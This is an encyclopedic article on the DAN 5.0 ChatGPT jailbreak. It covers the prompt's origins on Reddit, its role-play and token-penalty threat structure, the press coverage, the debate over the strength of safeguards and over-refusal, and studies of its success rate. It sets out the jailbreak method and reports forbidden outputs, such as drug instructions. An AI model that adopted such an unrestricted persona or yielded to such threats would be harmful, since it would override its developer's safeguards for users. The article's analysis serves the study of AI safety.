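# DAN 5.0: the February 2023 ChatGPT jailbreak that used a token penalty

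## The prompt and how it spread

DAN 5.0 was a prompt for the chatbot ChatGPT that the Reddit user SessionGloomy posted to the forum r/ChatGPT on 4 February 2023. Users pasted it into the chat window at the start of a conversation. In it, SessionGloomy told ChatGPT to play a different AI, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), that followed no rules, and added a game in which DAN had 35 tokens, would lose four for every refusal, and would cease to exist when they ran out. The aim was to get answers that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had trained the chatbot to withhold. Reddit users had been writing and revising DAN prompts since December 2022. This one became so much better known than the rest that Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, gives "DAN 5.0 Jailbreak" as a second name for the whole series in its entry *ChatGPT DAN*.

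### ChatGPT and its refusals

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 as a free research preview. Within two months it had 100 million users, according to Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego*. It ran on a language model from the company's GPT-3.5 series. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next and adding one of them. A model trained only to continue text from the internet will continue abusive text as readily as any other text, so a company that wants a polite assistant has to train it further.

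OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards replies that human raters prefer. OpenAI (2022) described the steps when it launched the chatbot. People the company calls AI trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply by how people would probably rank it. The company then adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more probable, and repeated the process several times. Where raters prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, this training makes the chatbot more likely to refuse.

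A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request because of its developer's rules. The model produces refusals word by word, like every other reply, and no separate mechanism guarantees them. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that a small change in the wording of a question could change the answer. The company also used an external safeguard, which is a filter outside the model that checks what goes in or comes out. This filter, the Moderation API, was meant to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe text, and OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe text and flag some safe text.

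A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from phones, and Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* compared the practice to unlocking an iPhone to run apps the manufacturer has not approved. People found jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the day it came out, and the post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several, including asking the chatbot to play a role. Role-play jailbreaks therefore predate DAN by about two weeks.

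### From the first DAN to the fifth

Accounts differ on who wrote the first DAN prompt. Know Your Meme credits the Reddit user Seabout, who on 15 December 2022 posted what the site describes as the first instructional guide. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) and Getahun's Insider article *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) credit another user, walkerspider. Both publications interviewed walkerspider, a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave his name only as Walker.

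The evidence favours walkerspider as DAN's originator. Seabout's post was titled "The Human version of DAN", which makes little sense unless readers already knew another version. Know Your Meme also reproduces a second prompt next to Seabout's, which asks for two answers to every question, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN, and begins by asking the date and time. That matches the walkerspider conversation in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, where DAN gives the date as 14 December 2022, the day before Seabout's post. The date alone is weak evidence, because DAN was supposed to make such things up and Kotaku calls it wrong, though a pure invention is unlikely to have landed so close. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* and Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* also name walkerspider. Seabout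 most likely posted a variation on a prompt that was already going round the forum.

Walker told Getahun that the original took about an hour and a half of testing. He had been reading posts on r/ChatGPT in which users made the chatbot imitate a computer terminal, discuss politics in the voice of a teenage "mean girl", or play "evil" versions of itself. His post rose to the top of the forum but got little attention outside it.

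The Washington Post reported that within days some users found the prompt had stopped working. Even when it answered as DAN, ChatGPT declined certain questions, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking the prompt, but they could not confirm it because the company updated ChatGPT often and seldom discussed particular fixes. Users changed the wording until the prompt worked again, then posted the result under a new version number. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0, by the user AfSchool, to 16 December. The user sinwarrior followed with version 2.5 after people noticed that certain words in the prompt were enough to make ChatGPT drop the role. DAN 3.0 came out on 9 January 2023, and Getahun names David Blunk as its creator. Know Your Meme's chronology then skips to 5.0.

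Each version of DAN was one user's rewrite of somebody else's text, and no single person managed the series, although the numbers look like those of software releases. Kotaku misread the numbers, reporting that DAN had "suffered five main deaths" by 7 February and had therefore reached version 6.0, as if the character moved up a number whenever its tokens ran out. The other accounts make clear that people wrote the new versions, mostly because the old ones had stopped working.

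SessionGloomy modeled the prompt on the opening of DAN 2.0. Walker told the Washington Post that by then users had noticed that asking ChatGPT merely to "pretend" to be DAN no longer got past its refusals. The new prompt therefore demanded a fuller commitment to the role, and SessionGloomy described the token system as the biggest change. According to Know Your Meme, the versions had been getting harsher in tone for some time, and 5.0 added a numerical penalty.

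### What the prompt contained

Gorrell printed DAN 5.0 in full in the publication Pirate Wires. The prompt is a little over 300 words long and often repeats itself, but it has a few distinct parts.

SessionGloomy's prompt first tells ChatGPT to play another AI model, one that has escaped the usual limits and need not obey rules set by others, including OpenAI's content policy, a point the prompt later repeats in capital letters. It then lists things that DAN can supposedly do and ChatGPT cannot, such as telling the time, browsing the internet (or simulating it) and predicting the future. DAN must never reply that it is unable to do something, and must make up the information instead. The prompt also sets a short phrase that the user will type whenever ChatGPT drops the role, to remind it to correct itself, a feature that goes back to walkerspider. The penalty comes next, and the prompt ends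 with a template for the answers and the remark that DAN is always sure of itself.

The prompt works against two kinds of "I can't". One is a refusal, where ChatGPT could write the text but its training steers it towards declining on ethical grounds. The other is an honest statement of inability. When walkerspider asked for the date and time, ordinary ChatGPT truthfully replied that it could not give them, because it had no live access to the web and its knowledge stopped in 2021. No OpenAI rule prevented it from answering. DAN gave a date and a time to the minute, and added that it had access to any information it wanted.

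SessionGloomy's prompt asked ChatGPT both to drop its ethical refusals and to answer questions when it would otherwise have admitted it didn't know. Only the first is a jailbreak in the sense defined above, because it can bring out something the developer meant to withhold, while the second produces fiction. The screenshots people shared mixed the two. According to Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, SessionGloomy advertised that DAN could argue that the Earth is purple, and got it to report that aliens had landed on the White House lawn and were negotiating with the President. SessionGloomy also conceded that DAN made things up more often than the ordinary chatbot, even on basic topics, as one would expect when the prompt ordered it to invent answers.

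In the text that Gorrell printed, ChatGPT loses tokens only when it declines to answer on ethical grounds, and Vice describes the rule the same way. Under that wording, if ChatGPT had admitted that it didn't know something, it would have broken the order to invent an answer but lost no tokens. Other summaries are looser. The Washington Post says ChatGPT lost tokens whenever it slipped out of character, and SessionGloomy's own post says it lost them for every rejected input.

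The penalty tokens were points in a game, unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that a language model processes. DAN started with 35 tokens and lost 4 for each refusal. Eight refusals left 3 tokens, and a ninth used up the rest. DAN could not earn tokens back, so answering questions between refusals did not change the balance.

The token count existed only as text in the conversation, with no program tracking it, and it changed when the user or ChatGPT wrote a new number. In practice, the user kept count. After a first refusal, Business Insider's reporter told the chatbot that it had lost four tokens and had 31 left. In another exchange, which Know Your Meme reproduces, the user reminded ChatGPT to stay in character and then typed the new total, also 31.

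Like the score, the threat had no mechanism behind it. The Washington Post pointed out that users had no power to shut ChatGPT down. A ninth refusal would not have deleted or paused anything, and the user could have kept typing or opened a new conversation without the game. SessionGloomy nevertheless believed that the token system had the effect of "scaring DAN into submission". The threat could still have affected ChatGPT's replies even though nobody could carry it out, because a language model responds to the text it is given, whether or not that text is true.

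### From Reddit to the newspapers

SessionGloomy's post went up on Saturday, 4 February. The next day, the venture investor Justine Moore shared it on Twitter with a screenshot of the token rules and the list of DAN's supposed abilities. Her tweet drew almost 7,300 likes in a day, by Know Your Meme's count. Moore also posted an exchange in which DAN solved a version of the trolley problem. A French user had recommended DAN on Twitter on 26 January, before the token system existed, and got nine likes. Some of the difference must be due to who was posting, but the threat of death also made the story easy to tell in one sentence.

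CNBC covered the prompt on 6 February, and Tangermann, writing for Futurism, credits CNBC with spotting the story first. Around the same time, SessionGloomy added a note to the Reddit post saying that DAN 5.0 seemed weaker than before and that OpenAI might be the cause. On Tuesday 7 February, other users posted DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN"), a version only a few lines long. Vice reported on the series as it stood that day. Business Insider published one of its reporters' trial of DAN 5.0, and Getahun's interviews with the makers of three of the versions appeared on 12 February. The Washington Post's article on DAN, which had begun as a forum joke in December, came out the week after Microsoft announced that it would build the technology behind ChatGPT into its search engine Bing.

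Much of this coverage drew on a single Reddit post by SessionGloomy. Garbage Day, Business Insider and Tangermann's article all included its line about scaring DAN into submission, and several outlets repeated its list of abilities. The number of articles is therefore little evidence of how well the prompt worked. Reporters at Vice, Business Insider and Pirate Wires also tried the prompt and added their own observations.

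OpenAI said nothing about DAN in public. It declined to comment to Vice and the Washington Post, and did not immediately respond to Insider. Some months later, Pero asked the company about jailbreaks for *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, an article in the magazine Inverse, and a spokesperson replied that no one was available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did talk about jailbreaking in general on Lex Fridman's podcast.

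SessionGloomy wrote a successor to DAN 5.0 called DAN Heavy, which Pero describes. A website called Jailbreak Chat opened early in 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported in April that visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. *Jailbreak Attacks*, an online guide, records a later variant of the token system in which DAN starts with 10 tokens, loses 5 for each refusal on grounds of OpenAI's policy and gains 5 for each question answered in character. Each answer offsets one refusal, so the tokens run out only when refusals outnumber answers by two. Know Your Meme describes DAN 5.0 as a system in which tokens "could be given or taken away", but in the text that Gorrell printed DAN can only lose them, and the reward was added later.

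## What people took the episode to show

By mid-February 2023, people were citing DAN to support different conclusions. Some critics thought it proved that OpenAI had put a thin layer of safeguards over a model that could still produce almost anything. OpenAI and some outside observers saw it as the public finding faults that the company could then fix. Many of the people who wrote the prompts complained that ChatGPT's rules were too strict, and several commentators thought the press had taken a game too seriously.

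### Why people wrote the prompts

The makers' motives were mixed and often not very serious. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task" to test whether it could get past the filters and see how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, also spoke of a "fun side" and likened the appeal to that of cyber security. Walker told The Washington Post that anyone who sees a system that can generate all types of content will want to know its limits. He hoped to show that the restrictions weren't as strict as they looked, and he meant DAN to be neutral, not evil.

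In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Alex Albert, the computer science student who created the website Jailbreak Chat, compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) attributed some of the appeal to a wish to prove that people were still smarter than machines.

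The maker of DAN 6.0 gave Vice more earnest reasons. He wanted to expose ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases", help programmers improve it by showing them its failures, and remind people that rules that restrict freedom are usually easy to get around.

### Safeguards on the surface

Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, summed up the critics' case when discussing a related trick. He had got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions, which included an instruction not to disclose them. Liu told the Washington Post that such easy workarounds made many safeguards seem "a little tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities".

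The best supported part of this view is the claim that the model retained its capabilities. RLHF can make refusals more common without removing the ability to write the forbidden text. If the model writes that text when given a different role, it could do so all along, and one clear success proves this however often the same prompt fails.

Yacine Jernite, who worked on machine learning and society at the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the practice of training a model on text full of abuse and prejudice and only then trying to stop it from repeating what it has learned. Jernite told Vice that such after-the-fact measures were "inherently limited". Developers could instead clean up the training text, but that is slower and far more expensive, so a company has to weigh safety against impressive output that it can sell.

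The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus was harsher. In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, he argued that ChatGPT's guardrails were "only skin deep" because it had no idea of right and wrong and produced its answers by matching the words of a prompt to words in its training data. Marcus included an experiment with DAN by the software engineer Shawn Oakley, who had also used other methods to get conspiracy theories and medical misinformation from the chatbot. Marcus expected OpenAI to patch such examples as they came to light and users to find new ones soon afterwards.

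Scott Alexander had made a more developed argument in December 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He started from an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalize about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still produce violent scenes. Alexander guessed that each further 6,000 examples might halve the rate again without ever bringing it to zero. On that assumption, ten rounds, or 60,000 examples, would leave about a thousandth of the original failures. That would greatly improve a chatbot, but it would not be enough for a system in which a single failure would be a disaster.

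Alexander worried that the leading companies could not make their systems behave as intended, and that people at those companies admitted to having no better method ready for the much more capable systems to come. He said readers should care about this even if they don't care whether a chatbot can be provoked into saying something racist. He added that a smarter AI might behave well during training and badly once nobody was watching. DAN is not evidence for that concern, and Alexander thought ChatGPT was too dumb to do this.

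When ChatGPT answered as DAN, it did what the user asked, so OpenAI lost control to its users, not to the model. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a later argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is based on a different weakness. MIRI quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that RLHF depends on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. People could tell that DAN's worst replies broke the rules. The difficulty was getting the model to refuse requests that were framed in an unfamiliar way.

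### Jailbreakers as unpaid testers

Sean McGregor, who founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organization behind the AI Incident Database, saw jailbreaks as useful to OpenAI. He told Getahun that the company was treating the chatbot as "a data operation", in which users' queries became examples that helped it build guardrails.

OpenAI described its approach similarly. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in the article by Metz that Fortune carried, that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Brockman said the company was considering a bounty program that would pay people for reporting such faults. In The Singju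 Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said the creativity of the whole world would outdo all the testers OpenAI could hire. The company therefore released its systems in a way that let it keep changing them.

But the same spokesperson said that OpenAI would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. SessionGloomy and the other DAN makers could therefore help the company while breaking its rules. Alexander, who suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to get this help, called users "free labor". Even so, he expected the method to work for a while. He thought OpenAI might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where a few determined experts can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended.

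OpenAI wrote in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that it cannot foresee everything users will type, so it relies on the model to generalize from its raters' judgments to new inputs. A reported jailbreak can give the model another example to learn from, but the fix protects against other jailbreaks only as far as the model generalizes.

Metz reported that one role-play prompt that could get ChatGPT's original model to explain lockpicking worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But a newer prompt, which presented the request as a translation job, could still get dangerous instructions out of GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks would stop working as users found others.

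### The dispute over strictness

SessionGloomy had described jailbreaking as a fun task, but some months after DAN 5.0 gave Pero a more political account, calling it "a response to needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI". The complaint dated back to the original Reddit post, which, as Tangermann shows, mocked ChatGPT's "ethical concerns" by spelling the phrase in alternating capitals. SessionGloomy may have been motivated by both fun and protest.

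Other makers put the point more mildly. Walker thought the restrictions were also blocking "content that probably shouldn't have been restricted". Blunk said OpenAI was right to want to be responsible for its model but had become "too restrictive". The DAN makers who spoke to Getahun generally agreed that some filters should exist, and Walker acknowledged that it was difficult to balance a safe model against one that would do anything. Several expected the argument to stop mattering once the public could use open-source models, which Blunk thought would have no restrictions.

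The complaint is strongest when the request is harmless. ChatGPT wouldn't predict the winner of a college basketball tournament until Riedl used a jailbreak, and then it picked the wrong team. Alexander showed ChatGPT avoiding the fact that men are on average taller than women, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. He blamed the training, in which raters want answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and pressure towards one aim can make answers worse on another.

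The complaint also had a partisan side. Gorrell described jailbreaks as a reaction to a common belief that ChatGPT leaned left, and cited its supposed refusal to write a poem about Donald Trump in a conversation where it praised Joe Biden. He added that other users had got admiring poems about Trump. In a tweet that The Grugq (2023) reproduced, Justine Moore introduced DAN as what Reddit users were doing "as ChatGPT becomes more restrictive".

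OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. On 16 February, twelve days after SessionGloomy's post, it said that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and sometimes answered ones it should have refused. It called any political bias a bug and promised an upgrade that would let users customize the chatbot within limits. In his interview with Fridman the next month, Altman said that users should have a lot of control "within some very broad bounds", and that "the whole reason for jailbreaking" was that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to give it to them. He compared the situation to iPhone jailbreaking, which he had once done himself. He said that people seldom did it any more, partly because it had become harder and partly because the phone now did much of what they wanted.

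Altman's explanation fits Riedl's basketball question well, but it doesn't fit people who broke the rules because they were rules, as Albert and SessionGloomy partly did. OpenAI's promised limits also wouldn't have allowed everything the jailbreak makers displayed, such as a statement SessionGloomy showcased in which DAN endorsed violence and discrimination on grounds of race, gender or sexual orientation.

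Vice rejected claims of built-in bias. It argued that text from the internet had given the model racist and sexist tendencies, and that the filters users called biased were there to counter them. For instance, when somebody asked ChatGPT whether a person should be tortured, it answered yes if the person came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Such answers are a good reason to have filters, but they don't show that OpenAI's filters blocked the right things. Vice went too far in describing the restrictions as simply a way to stop the chatbot from lying and harming marginalized groups, since OpenAI admitted that some refusals served no purpose. Marcus thought both camps were wrong to look for a political outlook, because ChatGPT's answers could swing left or right with the wording of the question.

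S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, was more concerned with who should be held responsible for the results. He compared AI to a public highway, where some people will always speed and the public expects the authorities to police the road as well as post a speed limit. By this analogy, OpenAI remained responsible for a safe service even when users deliberately broke its terms. Altman took a similar position, telling Fridman that the company was responsible for its tools and that the tools themselves could not be. That responsibility gives a company a reason to err on the side of refusing requests, which the DAN makers resented.

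### Doubts about the headlines

CNBC's *ChatGPT's jailbreak tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) described the token system dramatically, casting ChatGPT as an unwilling game show contestant who would die if it lost. Gorrell, whose attempt to use the prompt largely failed, thought DAN felt "more like a prototypical religious ritual". Users recited a long formula and then read success into ambiguous results. One of Moore's examples, DAN naming North Korea as the most inefficiently managed country, was not much of a breach, and neither was the tame joke about women that another user presented as a victory.

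In dot.LA's *How Redditors Convinced ChatGPT To Break All Its Rules*, Lon Harris argued that nobody had fooled the chatbot. He said it was play-acting for the user and was therefore working as its makers designed it to. The computer scientist Luis Ceze gave the Washington Post a similar explanation. Harris thought the likely harm was low while people used chatbots mainly to pass the time, but that reliable guardrails would matter far more once companies connected them to other computer systems.

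Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text, worried about the effects of exaggerating the danger. He acknowledged the obvious fear that if OpenAI couldn't keep ChatGPT out of an "evil mode", there was little hope for its successors. But he wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that the known harms so far were things like cheating on term papers, and that DAN, after explaining why shoplifting was awesome, would sometimes add that it was only joking. He thought the public would soon stop listening if experts called every rude or false answer a dangerous failure, and he wanted to keep such terms for cases where somebody was harmed or got real help with something like fraud.

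Some jailbreaks would have met that standard. Pero cites the security firm Check Point, which found would-be criminals using a fairly simple script to get around OpenAI's moderation and produce phishing scams and malware. The DAN prompts were less effective for this. DAN Heavy, a later prompt by SessionGloomy, could make ChatGPT play a Russian hacker, but the resulting "malware" was nonsense.

SessionGloomy made the same distinction between present and future, telling Pero that jailbreaking ChatGPT carried "easily manageable risks for now" but that the real danger would come when somebody jailbroke GPT-5 or a later model. Researchers at the security company NeuralTrust got harmful instructions out of GPT-5 in August 2025, according to OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025).

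### Where the views conflict

Many of these views are compatible. OpenAI said its own product could both refuse harmless questions and answer harmful ones, so the complaints that it was too strict and too weak don't contradict each other. Marcus believed ChatGPT responded largely to the surface of a request, which would explain both kinds of mistake. Alexander thought public testing would improve the product, but that the method behind the product would eventually fail. Aaronson's view that DAN did little damage is consistent with Liu's view that it exposed a real weakness. How strict a chatbot should be depends partly on values, so measuring DAN's success can't settle that question.

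The remaining disagreements depend on facts, including how often the prompt worked. A single success shows that the model still had the ability, but if most attempts failed, Gorrell's scepticism about the headlines was justified and OpenAI's safeguards were better than the screenshots suggested.

People also disagreed about whether the threat made ChatGPT more likely to comply. If it did, an empty warning that had no bearing on whether a request was harmful could weaken a refusal, which would support the critics who called the safeguards superficial. If the role-play alone got ChatGPT to comply, the tokens were closer to the ritual Gorrell had in mind.

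The most important question for the future is whether fixing known prompts makes a model better at refusing harmful requests in new forms. McGregor's and Brockman's case for public testing is much stronger if it does, but if each fix covers little more than the prompt that led to it, Marcus was right to expect an endless supply of new prompts.

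## How often it worked, and whether the threat mattered

DAN 5.0 worked some of the time. Journalists and Reddit users ran too few trials in February 2023 to give a rate, but in a larger test that spring, a prompt of that name got past the models' refusals in about three out of ten attempts. It's much less clear that the threat contributed, because there seems to be no published test of the prompt without it.

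### The trials of February 2023

SessionGloomy's screenshots are weak evidence, since someone advertising a prompt will usually show the attempts that succeeded. SessionGloomy did acknowledge limits in the accompanying text. The list of abilities that Know Your Meme reproduces promised content that broke OpenAI's policy if the user asked for it "indirectly". Tangermann quotes a further warning that ChatGPT might refuse to continue as DAN if a user made things "too obvious". Success therefore depended partly on how users phrased their questions.

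CNBC found that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best". When asked for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model, ChatGPT declined to make subjective statements about political figures, but DAN praised his bold decisions. DAN also wrote a violent haiku that ChatGPT had declined to write. When CNBC asked for more violence, the chatbot refused on ethical grounds, and after a few questions its ordinary refusals seemed to return.

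CNBC may not have used SessionGloomy's text. It describes prompts that produce two answers, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN, as some earlier versions did. In the DAN 5.0 prompt that Gorrell printed, the user asks only for DAN's answer.

Gorrell asked for help stealing candy from a gas station. ChatGPT took on the role readily and acted afraid at one point, but it wouldn't help with the theft, and the extra phrases another user recommended made no difference. Gorrell estimated that for every Reddit comment claiming the prompt worked, two said it didn't. This ratio isn't a success rate, because people choose whether to post, and some may have tried the prompt after OpenAI had changed the chatbot.

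Business Insider's reporter got further than Gorrell, obtaining an answer that praised Hitler's leadership and what looked like instructions for making crack cocaine. ChatGPT refused to answer a question about smuggling the drug into Europe, opening with "As DAN" and then citing OpenAI's policy.

People also meant different things when they said the prompt worked. Much of what users shared, such as the story of aliens on the White House lawn, was made up rather than an answer ChatGPT was forbidden to give. Tangermann reports that DAN 6.0, when asked for the sum of 1 and 1, gave the right answer with an obscenity added, but OpenAI had never restricted arithmetic. Ordinary ChatGPT had declined the question that led DAN to praise Trump, so that praise does count as a forbidden answer, though hardly a dangerous one.

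The drug instructions Business Insider got from ChatGPT look like the most serious success, but they may have been wrong. The prompt had told ChatGPT to make up whatever it didn't know, and the article doesn't mention any check of the instructions' accuracy. An attack success rate would still count the response because ChatGPT didn't refuse, whether or not the instructions were usable.

### Ninety-three attempts out of 200

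Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested jailbreaks on a much larger scale. They took 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat and wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They put every question to both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 five times with each prompt, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged by hand whether each answer broke the policy.

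Each prompt was tried 200 times on each model. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times (46.5%), while three later DAN prompts each succeeded between 196 and 200 times.

The figure for DAN 5.0 overstates how well the jailbreak worked. In two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, neither model ever refused, whichever jailbreak the researchers used. GPT-4 also answered all the questions in these categories without a jailbreak. One asked for the most effective way to target young voters, a question any campaign consultant might answer. OpenAI's written policy covered such uses, but the models had evidently not learned to refuse them.

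These two categories accounted for 50 of DAN 5.0's 200 attempts and, because all 50 succeeded, 50 of its 93 successes. They provide no evidence about the jailbreak. Without them, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts, or about 29%. Excluding them hardly changes the results for the later versions.

| Prompt | Successes, all eight categories | Successes, six categories with refusals | Corrected rate |
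|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak (GPT-4) | 58 of 200 | 8 of 150 | 5% |
| DAN 5.0 | 93 of 200 | 43 of 150 | 29% |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 of 200 | 146 of 150 | 97% |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 of 200 | 147 of 150 | 98% |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 of 200 | 150 of 150 | 100% |

DAN 5.0 probably did make forbidden answers more likely, but despite its newspaper coverage, it did much worse than the average prompt in the collection, which came from a website. Across the same six categories, the 78 prompts together succeeded in 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66% on GPT-4.

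The comparison with no jailbreak is less exact than it looks in the table. Liu and colleagues don't state which model produced the DAN counts, and their figures without a jailbreak are for GPT-4 only. A neighbouring table on types of prompt must describe GPT-3.5-Turbo, because it lists 1,519 successes on adult content for one type, more than the 1,354 for all the prompts together on GPT-4. The DAN counts probably come from GPT-3.5-Turbo too. That model may have answered more than 5% of the questions without any jailbreak, in which case DAN 5.0 added less than the table suggests. The 150 attempts were also only 30 questions asked five times each, so a different set of questions could have changed the rate considerably.

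It is also unclear whether the DAN 5.0 in Liu and colleagues' paper was SessionGloomy's text or another user's revision of it, since the paper names the prompt but doesn't print it. The paper gives its creation date as 25 February 2023, three weeks after SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0. It gives the same date for DAN 7.0, which Tangermann had already mentioned at around the time of CNBC's story. The most likely explanation is that somebody added several DAN prompts to Jailbreak Chat that day.

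The timing matters more, because Liu and colleagues finished collecting prompts on 27 April, almost three months after SessionGloomy's post. OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. Liu and colleagues attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having noticed the older prompts and started to block them. If they are right, the prompt worked more often on 4 February than in their test. But they tested all the versions in the same period, so they couldn't tell whether later DAN prompts did better because of OpenAI's changes or because they were better written. The 29% is a reasonable estimate of how often DAN 5.0 worked in spring 2023, but not on its first weekend.

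Later studies of similar prompts found rates close to this. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) combined 448 jailbreaks with malicious questions and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Human annotators graded each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Among prompts that asked the model to simulate another AI, as DAN did, 27% of replies were not refusals. The best of five replies to each question scored only 0.91 on average, but the scores varied widely, which suggests that the models tended either to refuse every time or to answer in some detail. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reported a success rate of 31.8% for DAN prompts in its collection of attack conversations, excluding one unusually easy task. The studies asked different questions and used different sets of prompts, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

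### Was the model scared?

SessionGloomy claimed that whenever DAN started refusing, users could threaten it with losing tokens, and it would then say "almost anything". The Washington Post found that many others who had tried the prompt agreed. In their posts, ChatGPT went back to answering as DAN when it was about to lose tokens.

In two published exchanges, the chatbot refused a question, then answered it after the user deducted four tokens. A Business Insider reporter had asked about crack cocaine, and Justine Moore had asked her version of the trolley problem.

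Neither exchange shows that the deduction caused ChatGPT to answer. Moore's message also included a reminder to stay in character, a tactic older than the tokens. Business Insider didn't try asking again without the penalty. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If every attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, 29% of refusals would be followed by an answer on the next try, even without a new threat. Attempts aren't independent, since ChatGPT may refuse some questions every time, but a single reversal is still weak evidence. Business Insider's reporter also deducted tokens over the smuggling question, and ChatGPT kept refusing.

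In Gorrell's trial, ChatGPT acted frightened but gave no forbidden answer. A screenshot of ChatGPT sounding afraid can easily be mistaken for evidence that it gave in.

Luis Ceze explained to The Washington Post how a threat could work on ChatGPT even though it feels no fear. People have written many scenes in which someone receives a death threat, and in many of them the victim shows fear and obeys. A frightened, obedient reply is therefore a likely continuation of the text after a threat, and ChatGPT could produce one without wanting to survive.

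This explains how the threat could have had an effect, but it doesn't establish that it did. People in stories also defy threats, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to make refusals likely after certain requests. Only a test could show whether the frightened reply was more probable than a polite refusal.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a fuller account along the same lines in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They described a chatbot as playing a character that the developer first sketches and the conversation then extends or overwrites. A user can therefore lead it into a part its designers never intended. Most of the characters in its training text are humans who want to stay alive, so a chatbot may say what a person might say under threat, even though there is "no-one at home" who is afraid.

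They added that a model never fully commits to one character. They compared it to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. On this view, the chatbot in a DAN conversation could continue as either DAN or the ordinary assistant in each reply. That fits CNBC's sporadic results. It would also explain the refusal that began "As DAN" and then quoted OpenAI's rules, which would be odd if the prompt had switched the chatbot from one fixed personality to another.

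The account is less helpful on the threat, which could lead to either submission or hostility. Shanahan and colleagues point out that science fiction often features an AI that attacks people to protect itself, and that a chatbot may play that part too. They were also writing mainly about models before any training with human feedback. ChatGPT had gone through a lot of this training, and they said the effect of such training on their account was unclear.

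### What a test would need

To find out whether the threat mattered, someone would have to run the same prompt many times with and without it, on the same model and questions. Deleting the passage wouldn't be enough, because a shorter prompt might do worse whatever words were removed. *Don't Listen To Me* found a modest correlation, of about 0.2, between a prompt's length and its success. In the text that Gorrell printed, the passage on tokens also repeats that DAN is not allowed to refuse, so deleting it would remove that order too. A fair control would keep the order and replace only the penalty with harmless text of similar length.

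Liu and colleagues compared whole prompts that differ in many ways, so their results don't isolate the effect of the token penalty. Their later DAN versions succeeded in nearly every attempt. If those versions had dropped the tokens, that would show a DAN prompt can work without them, but the paper doesn't describe what they contained. Among other descendants of DAN 5.0, at least one kept a token system and added rewards, while the part of SessionGloomy's DAN Heavy that Inverse printed relies on the role and a list of banned phrases, with no penalty.

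The earlier DAN prompts, from December and January, had no tokens, and users still got answers with them until the prompts stopped working. A DAN jailbreak therefore did not always need a threat. The threat might still have helped in February, when ChatGPT had become harder to jailbreak.

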